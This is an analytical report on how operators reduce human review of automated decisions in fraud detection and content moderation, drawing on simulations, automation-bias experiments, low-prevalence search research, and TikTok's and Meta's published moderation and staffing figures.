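A manager who runs a review operation sees cost per case and waiting time every day but may never see errors among automated cases. If managers' bonuses depend on cost and waiting time, the theory predicts that they will loosen thresholds most where errors are hardest to measure. It predicts that reviewers paid by the case will hurry for the same reason. It would be evidence against the theory if managers with cost bonuses loosened thresholds no more than those on fixed pay, or if measuring errors better and rewarding accuracy made no difference. The theory also implies that thresholds need not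 drift where an operator measures errors well and holds managers accountable for them.

These theories explain why a threshold might drift but do not show that any threshold has. Rasmussen and Vaughan reasoned largely from disasters, which cannot be used to determine how many organizations resisted the same pressure. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own cases, the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The pattern therefore looks common, but establishing it for deferral systems would require records of coverage and errors over time.

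### What leaves with the reviewers

Restoring a review team takes longer than changing a threshold back, which an operator can do in a minute. Vaughan describes how NASA cut its safety staff while the number of flights rose, and handed more of the work to contractors to save money. Many of its technical experts ended up overseeing contractors from a desk, and the agency's expertise declined. NASA made improvements after *Challenger*, but later budget decisions undid some of them.

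Reviewers also produce the labels that keep a model current. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts every day. Investigators check them, and their answers train a part of the system that is especially important for keeping up with changes in fraud. In *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024), adding human labels improved models' ability to rank fraud above honest cases, by an average of 7.24% on one dataset and 5.32% on another. An operator that dismisses its reviewers to save their wages may find a year later that the model has become worse at the cases they used to label.

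By then it will also be harder to tell whether the reviewers would do better, because there will be no recent human decisions to compare with. For the same reason, as Leitão and colleagues point out, an operator can't use a learning-to-defer system's own operating data to update it.

Little is lost by dismissing reviewers if the work is simple and new staff can learn it in a week. The loss is large if the reviewers are investigators who have spent years learning how a particular fraud ring works. Waiting to automate is then valuable, even if it wastes some wages, because an operator who automates too early may be unable to go back. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence before dismissing reviewers than before changing a setting that can be reversed the next day.

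### Forces that push back

Errors come to light if the people they harm challenge the operator. Those people must first notice the error, care enough to pursue it and be able to trace it to the operator's decision. Wrongful action often meets these conditions. A user whose post disappears or a patient whose claim is refused usually knows about it, and can point to a specific decision when appealing, suing or calling a journalist. A regulator can examine the same decision.

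Missed harm rarely produces such a complaint, partly because nobody is notified when the system takes no action. People who lose money to a scam on a social network will probably blame the scammer, and they have no way of knowing that a model checked the post and let it through. Undetected insurance fraud raises each policyholder's premiums by too little for anyone to investigate.

Card payments are an exception. *SR-Fraud* (2026) explains that missed fraud shows up in completed transactions, but when a payment is wrongly blocked, nobody can see what the honest customer would have done. Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, and a chargeback then takes the money back from the merchant. A customer whose card is wrongly declined may just use another one. Lending has the same asymmetry, since a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal, as D'Amour notes, mostly hurts the applicant.

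The pushback an operator faces depends on who notices the error and whether they can penalize the operator for it. If the drift theories are right, social media platforms should accumulate more missed harm than wrongful removals, whereas card companies should take less care to avoid blocking honest customers than to avoid letting fraud through. Even chargebacks miss some errors. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their card statements, so the labels that depend on their reports are incomplete.

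Appeals are selective labels too, because they come only from people who know how to appeal and think it worth the effort. A fall in appeals may mean that there are fewer mistakes or that the appeal form has become more tedious. Pressure over wrongful action doesn't necessarily restore human review. A platform criticized for deleting harmless posts can require a higher score before it deletes anything, and leave the rest up without showing them to a moderator. Complaints about deletions will fall, and the harmful posts it now misses are less likely to prompt new complaints.

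Regulators can look for errors that nobody complains about, but they often depend on the operator for information. NASA had an independent external safety panel, but Vaughan found that the panel inspected infrequently and that problems reached safety staff only if NASA's own engineers had already called them serious. Barkett and colleagues describe a closer dependence at Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. If a regulator asked the insurer in the example for its error figures in year 3, the insurer would truthfully report 600 frauds found and no known errors among the claims it paid automatically.

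## What experiments and simulations show about sending people fewer cases

When operators cut reviews, they stop seeing the errors that result. In an experiment or simulation, researchers know the right answer to every case, including the ones nobody reviews, so they can send people more or fewer cases and count the errors.

### Simulated teams of fraud analysts

Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, has run some of the most relevant simulations. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) added decisions by 50 synthetic analysts to a public set of artificial applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. Each analyst is a formula that starts with the right answer and reverses it with a probability that depends on the details of the application and, for many of the analysts, on the model's fraud score.

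The system refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next-highest to randomly chosen analysts until they had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. The researchers set that capacity at 20% or 50% of applications. They also varied the batch size, the number of absent analysts and the make-up of the team, for 300 test scenarios in all. The table shows a weighted total of errors, in which a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as about 0.05. Each figure is an average over the scenarios reported for that team.

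| Team | No human review | Up to 20% reviewed | Up to 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 918 | 757 | 754 |
| Standard analysts | 918 | 741 | 735 |
| Analysts heavily swayed by the model's score | 918 | 815 | 815 |
| Analysts biased against older applicants | 918 | 730 | 717 |

With the mixed team, review cut the cost of errors by about 18%, and almost all of that gain came from the first 20% of applications. The next 30% had low fraud scores, so they probably contained so few frauds that the analysts' wrongful refusals canceled out the benefit of catching them. An operator in this simulation could have gone from reviewing half of all applications to reviewing a fifth with almost no increase in the cost of errors. But the simulation has no results between 20% and zero, where nearly all the benefit disappears. Real fraud teams may well work in that range, since Leitão and colleagues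 give 5% as a typical share for online purchases.

With a queue of the same length, analysts who relied heavily on the model's score saved about 40% less than standard analysts. The biased team had the lowest cost because the measure doesn't account for who gets refused. When half of applications went to that team, honest applicants in one age group were about five times as likely to be refused as those in the other, compared with three times when the model decided alone.

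Assigning cases well can matter as much as having reviewers at all. Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF, their 2024 method for dividing cases among people with limited workloads, on teams of nine simulated analysts and one model. The cases were applications that another model had already flagged, and each team member, including the model, got about a tenth of them. In one typical scenario, the loss from errors per 100 flagged applications was 4.58 when the team's model decided every case, 4.0 with random assignment, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Across all six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the loss by 8.4% on average, although in one it did no better than random assignment.

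DeCCaF has to learn each analyst's strengths from past decisions, and it did worse when trained on fewer of them. An operator who cuts reviews would also have less of this data. However, people handled about 90% of the flagged cases in every test, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of reducing that share.

Both simulations assume that reviewers are useful and that their work doesn't change with the workload. In the DeCCaF tests, the researchers built every analyst to do better on average than refusing all flagged applications. Synthetic analysts also don't get tired, rush through a long queue or wonder why the machine deferred a case.

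### Language models with a limited review budget

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how many of language models' confident mistakes on financial questions would reach reviewers if people could check 10–30% of the answers. When reviewers could check 20%, methods that judged confidence from the model's output caught only 7–25% of these mistakes. Choosing the same number of answers at random would catch about 20%.

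Confident errors are, almost by definition, hard for such methods to find. Probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity, did better and caught 26–40% of them, but most still went unreviewed. The tests used small open models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so the percentages may differ for today's leading systems.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If an operator switched models and kept the same review budget because accuracy had hardly changed, they could end up with too few reviewers.

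Researchers are also looking for better ways to choose which cases to send to people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict when a language model will get a content moderation decision wrong, and weighs the cost of that error against the cost of a review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the most likely errors are not always the best ones to send to people, because a reviewer may be unable to fix them or they may do little harm. In its simulation, ranking answers by the value of a review beat ranking them by risk on one measure and about matched it on another. That result depended on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

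### How people react when the machine defers

Simulations usually assume that a person decides a deferred case the same way they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read the records of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

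Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions. One showed all the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. The other hid the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table compares decisions on the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden.

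| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such a tool in their practice and by only two among those who had. (Everyone did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from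 that baseline.)

An earlier experiment found that people judged cases more accurately when told that an AI had deferred on them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all of the photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told of the deferral, perhaps because they expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing them the AI's guess made them less accurate on average. When the guess was wrong and the deferral wasn't mentioned, they were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

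The two studies may disagree because the wildlife model gave no other information about a deferred photograph, whereas the clinicians often saw predictions for the patient's other possible conditions. In either case, the wording on a reviewer's screen changed the error rate by several percentage points. An estimate of reviewers' accuracy from before the AI was introduced may therefore be wrong for the cases it defers.

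### Harder cases and more time for each

A smaller queue can give reviewers more time per case. Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferring only 1% of the wildlife photographs would cut review time from 302 hours a month to about three, even if people spent up to ten seconds on each difficult image. They also calculated from past human answers that the combined system was more accurate than either the AI or a person alone.

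But the remaining cases are much harder. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of the photographs in the project's ordinary collection, while the people in the experiment were right on roughly 60% of the test images. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants were different people and the researchers had balanced the test images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Still, the participants often struggled with the same images as the AI. Without seeing its guess, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

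This makes it easy to misjudge reviewers after a cut. If an operator sends them only the hardest cases, their error rate will probably rise even if they work just as carefully as before. A manager who compares that rate with last year's, or with the AI's error rate on easy cases, could conclude that the reviewers have become worse and should handle even fewer cases.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people who supervise AI programs that write software should also concentrate a fixed amount of effort on selected cases. If every action needs the same review, the programs can produce so much work that reviewers start to skim. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, in which sending the reviewer more cases can make the outcome worse. Here too, the operator loses the benefit of a shorter queue if it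 also cuts reviewers' hours.

More time may not be enough if the material is hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. When given a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

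Better tools can also save labor without taking cases away from people. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking debt cases in which the court may rule against someone who never responded. Reviewers with the assistant took 24–34% less time and made fewer errors. The study had too few defective cases to show reliably whether reviewers caught more of them, and some apparent changes reflected only one or two cases.

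### Looking for errors that are almost never there

People who search for something rare often miss it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this in 2005 with visual search experiments, and many others have since confirmed it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people can still tell a target from a distraction about as well, but are much more likely to answer that nothing is there. The true effect may be smaller than the published average, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

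The problem also affects professionals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%. The researchers had picked the cases for the study, as they explain in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, so the 30% is not the hospital's overall miss rate.

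Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from an airport baggage screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

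A shorter deferral queue could therefore make reviewers more alert, because the machine would get a larger share of the cases in it wrong. Auditors who check a random sample of automated cases may become less alert, since they rarely see an error. If the machine gets 0.5% of its automated cases wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five errors, whereas 1,000 deferred cases with a 15% machine error rate contain 150. If auditors missed 30% of the errors, as the radiologists did with cancers, they would find three or four of the five and estimate the error rate at about 0.35%. The operator would then think its automated decisions were more accurate than they are.

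It is uncertain how well this carries over to reading claims or posts, because searching an X-ray for a hidden object is different from deciding whether a remark counts as harassment. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people started to include milder examples in it. Auditors who get no feedback might likewise start to count acceptable decisions as errors, which would make the machine look worse than it is.

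### Haste, fatigue and a wandering mind

Some misses come from answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people get used to answering quickly when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct their last response. An "undo" button might therefore help reviewers who make hasty mistakes, but not those who never saw the error.

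Inattention also causes people to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of searches. They found that people missed the rare targets mostly when their minds had wandered from the task. This matters for reviewers who spend all day approving cases that are nearly always fine.

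The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign that time limits strengthened the effect of rarity, but tasks with tight deadlines also tended to be simpler in other ways. Their result concerns how rarity changes people's answers, so it doesn't show that reviewers can work faster without making more mistakes. It also doesn't show what happens when an insurer or a platform gives its staff only seconds for each case.

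Making people take longer hasn't reliably solved the problem either. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas not yet searched. They had more success adding searches with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 searches. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 searches and showed them the right answer after each added one. For about half of the students, every added search contained a target. For the rest, half of the added searches did.

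The benefit of planting targets depended on how closely they resembled the real ones. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind researchers planted more often. An operator could plant known errors in an audit queue, but this would probably make auditors better at spotting familiar errors, not new types of fraud.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned organizations different cost targets and measured how they changed their thresholds for deferring cases. Alves and colleagues set the share of cases that people could review in the FiFAR simulation, and Bondi and colleagues chose the 1% deferral rate for their wildlife photographs. These studies can show how errors change when people see fewer cases, but not whether managers under cost pressure will choose to send them fewer.

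A large company with many similar review teams could run such a test. It would give some teams a tighter budget, let their managers set the thresholds, and have outside experts check the same number of automated decisions from every team. The company would have to pay for those checks, accept that the experiment might expose some customers to more errors, and publish the result even if its managers had cut human review too far.

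## Published figures on automated removals and moderator numbers

Without an experiment of that kind, the best record of what operators do is in the reports they must publish. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report every six months on what they remove, how accurate their automated systems are and how many people moderate. TikTok's reports are especially relevant because its moderator numbers have fallen sharply while its published share of automated removals has risen.

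### TikTok in the EU since 2023

| Period | Moderators | Removals | Removed without a person | Published "accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | 4.0m | 45% | 94% |
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | 13.0m | 49% | 98.6% |
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | 22.2m | – | – |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 22.7m | – | 99.1% |
| January–June 2025 | about 4,500 | 27.8m | – | 99.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 112m | 93.8% | 97.6% |
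| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 104m | 94.1% | – |

The first two rows come from TikTok's full report for the EU (TikTok, 2023) and the one it published three months later, and their automated shares are calculated from the counts of removals. Most of the later moderator numbers come from the trade press. The figure of 6,354 is the count for the end of June 2024, according to Social Media Today (2024), though it is often dated October 2024, when TikTok published it. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) gives the same number. The count for December 2024 is from Social Media Today (2025). For the first half of 2025, Social Media Today gives only a fall of 26% since September 2023, which works out at about 4,500. The figure of 3,674 is calculated from a later report by Social Media Today (2026) that TikTok had added 64 moderators to reach 3,738.

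TikTok had 41% fewer EU moderators in the first half of 2026 than in June 2024. Between 2023 and the first half of 2026, its monthly users in the EU rose from about 136 million to 189 million, and the number of users per moderator rose from 22,000 to roughly 51,000.

The automated share is harder to follow. In its third *Digital Services Act* report, TikTok announced in 2024 that automation was removing 80% of violating videos, up from 62% the year before. Its EU reports for 2023 give 45% and 49%, so the 62% must count something else, perhaps only videos or perhaps removals worldwide. Adding the 80% to the table would make the trend look smoother than the evidence supports.

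The addition of comments also explains the jump from 27.8 million removals to 112 million. TikTok included them for the first time in the second half of 2025, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) points out. Comments are short and plentiful, and software probably removes nearly all the ones that break the rules. If the old types of content still accounted for 27.8 million removals and software alone made the other 84 million, then the 6.9 million or so removals made by people were all of the old types, and the automated share for those types was only 75%. The true share may well be higher, but the 93.8% can't be compared with earlier figures in the table.

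The number of removals by people is more informative than their share. People made about 6.6 million removals on TikTok in the last three months of 2023, a rate of about 13 million per half-year, and about 6.1 million in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure also includes comments, which can only have raised it. People's removals of videos, livestreams and ads have therefore fallen by at least half, provided that TikTok means the same thing by "removed automatically" in 2023 and "without human review" in 2026. This may be because automated systems reach the obvious violations first, but people are making fewer removals, and the drop roughly matches the fall in staff.

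### Accuracy figures that measure different things

TikTok's published error rate fell from about 6% in September 2023 to 1.4% at the end of that year. Its systems can hardly have improved that much in three months. More likely, TikTok changed what it counted.

TikTok's 94% accuracy figure for September doesn't match its definition of accuracy, which is the share of appealed videos and ads that it does not reinstate. The company received 472,254 appeals that month and reinstated 267,140 items, so more than half of appeals succeeded. The 94% makes sense only as the share of all removals that were not reinstated, whether or not anyone appealed.

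In the next report, TikTok widened the measure to include restrictions, such as keeping a video out of the main feed. It reported 61 million restrictions and 13 million removals. It reinstated or lifted restrictions on 945,095 items, which is 7.3% of removals but only 1.3% of removals and restrictions together, close to the published 1.4%. The comparison is rough because the totals include decisions by people and some appeals concern decisions from an earlier period, which is why TikTok warns against comparing the figures directly. On these figures, reversals rose slightly as a share of removals while the published error rate fell by three-quarters.

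TikTok's next two figures look steady, at 99.1% for "automated moderation technologies" in its fourth *Digital Services Act* report (February 2025) and 99.2% for "our moderation systems" in its fifth (August 2025). According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, common templates took effect in July 2025 because earlier reports had varied so widely. The templates include three separate measures of accuracy, and platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026.

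For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected those measures from the data files. TikTok's were 91.8% accuracy, 97.6% precision and 93.8% recall. Precision is the share of automated removals that were right, and recall is the share of violating content that the system caught. The 97.6% that the company described as decisions "confirmed as correct", in a sentence quoted by Social Media Today (2026), is therefore precision. The earlier 99.2% can't be soundly compared with either the new 97.6%, which would suggest a small decline in quality, or the new 91.8%, which would suggest a large one.

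TikTok's reported accuracy of 91.8% seems to leave out nearly all the harmless posts that its system correctly left alone, although these are the great majority on any platform. For every 1,000 posts the system rightly removed, a precision of 97.6% means it also removed about 25 harmless ones, and a recall of 93.8% means it missed about 66 violations. If the calculation covers only these posts, the system was right on 1,000 out of 1,091, or 91.7%, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

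Facebook evidently counts harmless posts in its accuracy figure. It reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, with a recall of only 52%, which is possible because harmless posts far outnumber the rest. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy on users' content and a recall of 0.15%. On accuracy alone, both would rank far above TikTok.

TikTok's recall and its share of violating content removed without human review are also both 93.8%. This could be a coincidence. But if TikTok counts a violation as "missed" only when a person later removes it, the two figures measure the same thing, and a platform that measures recall this way could raise it by employing fewer people to find what the machine missed. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

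In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), a team at Meta, examine how far anyone could check such numbers. They note that the DSA doesn't define accuracy, so a platform may calculate it from complaints or from a new review of sampled decisions, or may give only a description in words. They object most to the first method. If accuracy means the share of decisions that survive complaints, no number of complaints can contradict it, and a platform can improve its score by upholding fewer complaints. TikTok calculated its 2023 figures this way. Reviewing a sample of decisions again is a better method, though the reviewers apply the same platform rules and may miss the same errors.

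### A share of removals is not a share of decisions

Coverage includes every decision, even the decision to leave a post up. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in one quarter, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to ITWeb. Automated systems removed 152.5 million of them, or 87%. People may have played a part in the other 23 million or so removals, out of some 35 billion uploads. Even if moderators had looked at ten videos for each one they removed, they would have seen less than 1% of all uploads.

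On that scale, coverage was above 99% long before the recent cuts, and readers can infer almost nothing about it from a rise in the automated share of removals from 93.8% to 94.1%. If TikTok stopped reviewing half of its borderline videos and left them up, people would remove fewer posts and the automated share would rise, just as it would if the models had improved. The report would then appear to show progress in detection even though only human review had changed.

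To tell these apart, one would need to know which cases people no longer see. TikTok said in 2023 that moderators review content that the software flags but can't decide on, posts that users report, videos that reach a certain number of views, and some appeals. It doesn't publish the software's confidence thresholds, the number of views that triggers a review, or how many posts reach moderators by each route. A change in any of these would change the work of thousands of moderators without appearing directly in the published tables.

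The figures by type of harm are also hard to interpret. In the last quarter of 2023, software alone removed 12,001 of the 1.9 million items that broke TikTok's rules on youth safety, or 0.6%. Social Media Today puts automated detection in that category at 77% for the first half of 2025. The totals don't show whether the gap reflects a large shift of sensitive decisions from people to machines, a change in how TikTok sorts its removals, or the difference between detecting a violation and removing it.

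The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record the reasons for each moderation decision, which should provide a check on their transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database from the second half of 2025 as fully automated, in line with its reports. But the database holds 169 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms, while its transparency report counts 259 million. Other platforms' records are worse. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made by people, even though most came on the day of the post. Differences between platforms in published levels of automation therefore partly reflect differences in how they report their decisions.

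None of these sources counts harm that nobody found. Agarwal and colleagues write that measuring recall requires finding violations among the posts that stayed up.

### Questions from parliaments about the job cuts

Late in 2024, TikTok dismissed its whole team of 300 moderators in the Netherlands, according to *Lay-off of TikTok's entire content moderation team in the Netherlands*, a question politicians put to the European Commission. They asked whether a platform with 5.7 million Dutch users could handle reports and complaints properly without staff in the country who speak the language and know the context.

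TikTok counted only 162 Dutch-language moderators at the end of 2023, so many of the 300 probably worked in other languages. The published counts go by language, so they would show the loss of a language but not the closure of an office. Virkkunen (2025) answered for the Commission that the DSA sets no specific rules on how much a platform must spend on moderation. The DSA allows automated moderation but requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". A fall in staff is therefore not a breach in itself, and a regulator would have to show that decisions got worse.

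In the UK, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned TikTok in 2025 about roughly 400 job cuts in its London trust and safety team. TikTok said the cuts were part of a reorganization that would concentrate the work in fewer places and use more AI. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, was not satisfied with the evidence that users would be as safe afterwards.

Overall figures can't easily settle the disagreement, because most of the cases they cover are easy. The error rate on the posts that the London moderators used to handle would be a fairer test, but TikTok hasn't published that figure for any of its cuts.

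### What appeals and outside disputes add

Appeals are selective labels, so their success rate can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Agarwal and colleagues argue that successful appeals still provide a minimum. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unusual. If the platform had promised an error rate below 3%, it missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or favors.

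The reversals must concern the same removals, and the second reviewer must apply the same standard to the same evidence. TikTok's published totals don't establish that either condition is met, so its 8.36 million worldwide video reinstatements in the quarter described above only suggest a minimum of about 4.8%.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the company. In the second half of 2024, TikTok removed almost 23 million items and received 173 such disputes. The independent bodies closed 59 of them, disagreeing with TikTok in 17, agreeing in 13 and reaching no formal decision in 29. TikTok therefore lost 57% of the decided cases, or 29% of all closed cases. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that, across platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision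 in 52% of resolved disputes.

The 52% means that an independent reader disagrees with the platform in many of the cases people care enough to pursue. It does not mean that platforms get half their decisions wrong, because these disputes are a tiny, self-selected group, probably full of borderline cases and mostly about wrongful action. Neither figure separates decisions by machines from decisions by people, so a rise over time would not prove that automation was the cause.

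### Spring 2020, when the moderators went home

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent large numbers of moderators home because of the pandemic. Many could not do the work from home for privacy and safety reasons, so within days the platforms had to rely more on software. The effect of losing reviewers is easier to see here than in cuts made to save money, because the companies had not waited until their models were ready.

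YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to its transparency reports. The company explained in August that it had to choose between enforcing too little and too much, and had chosen to remove more, accepting that some harmless videos would come down. It also limited the penalties that normally follow a removal. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25% to 50%.

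YouTube reinstated about 41,000 videos in the first quarter and 160,000 in the second. The 5.3 million additional removals therefore came with about 119,000 additional reinstatements, or a little over 2%. This is a very low minimum for the error rate among the additional removals, because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. The doubling of the success rate for appeals is better evidence that the quality of removal decisions fell. If the extra appeals had come from people with weaker cases, the rate should have gone down.

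Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million between the first and second quarters, which the company attributed largely to better detection technology in several languages. On Instagram, which it also owns, removals of content about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.3 million to about 275,000, which it attributed to having fewer reviewers. There is little reason to think that people had suddenly stopped posting such material, so most of the difference, about a million items, presumably stayed up.

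Appeals would not have revealed this, and at Facebook they also caught few of the posts removed by mistake. With so few reviewers, the company could not always offer an appeal, and the number of appeals in its report dropped steeply. Someone reading only the count of restored posts would have thought Facebook was making fewer mistakes.

Both companies later reversed part of the change. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* in September 2020 that the company was bringing back human reviewers because machines had been less precise than people. At Instagram, removals of suicide and self-injury content returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter as review capacity recovered. Hate speech removals on Facebook stayed near their new level, at about 22 million, so Facebook kept automating the work that software could apparently do.

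The episode is limited evidence because people spent more time online in those months and posted different things, and the first quarter already included two weeks of the disruption. The models of 2020 were also far weaker than today's. But it is a rare case of reviewers leaving and returning within a few months, and the Instagram figures fell when they left and rose when they came back. In 2026 Meta, Facebook's owner, decided to hand more of this work to AI, this time by choice and with much better models.

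## Company statements and insider accounts of Meta's move to AI review

Meta has described its move to AI review in public reports since early 2025, and employees have described it to journalists. Meta and the employees agree that people now review much less, but they disagree about why and about whether moderation has become better or worse.

### Stricter removals and a shorter queue

In early 2025 Meta raised the confidence its automated systems needed to remove content, the opposite of what cost pressure would be expected to cause. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off systems that made too many mistakes and began requiring several layers of review for some removals. For less serious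 violations, it relied more on users to report problems.

A higher removal threshold doesn't necessarily mean more human review, because the platform can leave up the posts that fall below it. Meta removed less content in a range of policy areas that quarter and found a smaller share of it before users reported it, so many borderline posts probably stayed up without a reviewer looking at them.

Meanwhile, Meta also began using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were "highly confident" that the posts broke no rule. Meta said this let reviewers concentrate on posts that were more likely to break the rules, which is a good use of limited staff if the models' confidence is justified. But it gave no error rate for the posts the models took out, and a harmful post removed from the queue this way stays up.

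Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the US had fallen by half by the end of March and by more than 75% by August. The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen much less, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) still put it at about one in ten worldwide. The figures cover different countries and perhaps different kinds of removal, but they suggest that Meta avoided mistakes largely by removing less. Meta also acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had increased the amount of violent and graphic content on Facebook, an admission it had little reason to invent.

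### From "the next few years" to half of all requests

In December 2025 Meta announced that it would switch to newer language models "over the next few years", with less human review in areas that are easy to automate. Meta (2026) repeated that timetable on March 19 and added that it would rely less on outside vendors. Accenture has supplied some of Meta's human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). On a companion page, Meta called the goal "AI-first enforcement" and reserved some decisions for people, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. In May it announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with harmful content, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) by the digital-rights network APC.

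The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Meta planned to give AI nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

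These shares refer to cases that used to reach a person, which were always a small part of the total. Replacing most human reviews would therefore barely change automated coverage. If reviewers used to see 1% of all posts, replacing half of their reviews would raise coverage from 99% to 99.5%, and replacing nine in ten would raise it to 99.9%.

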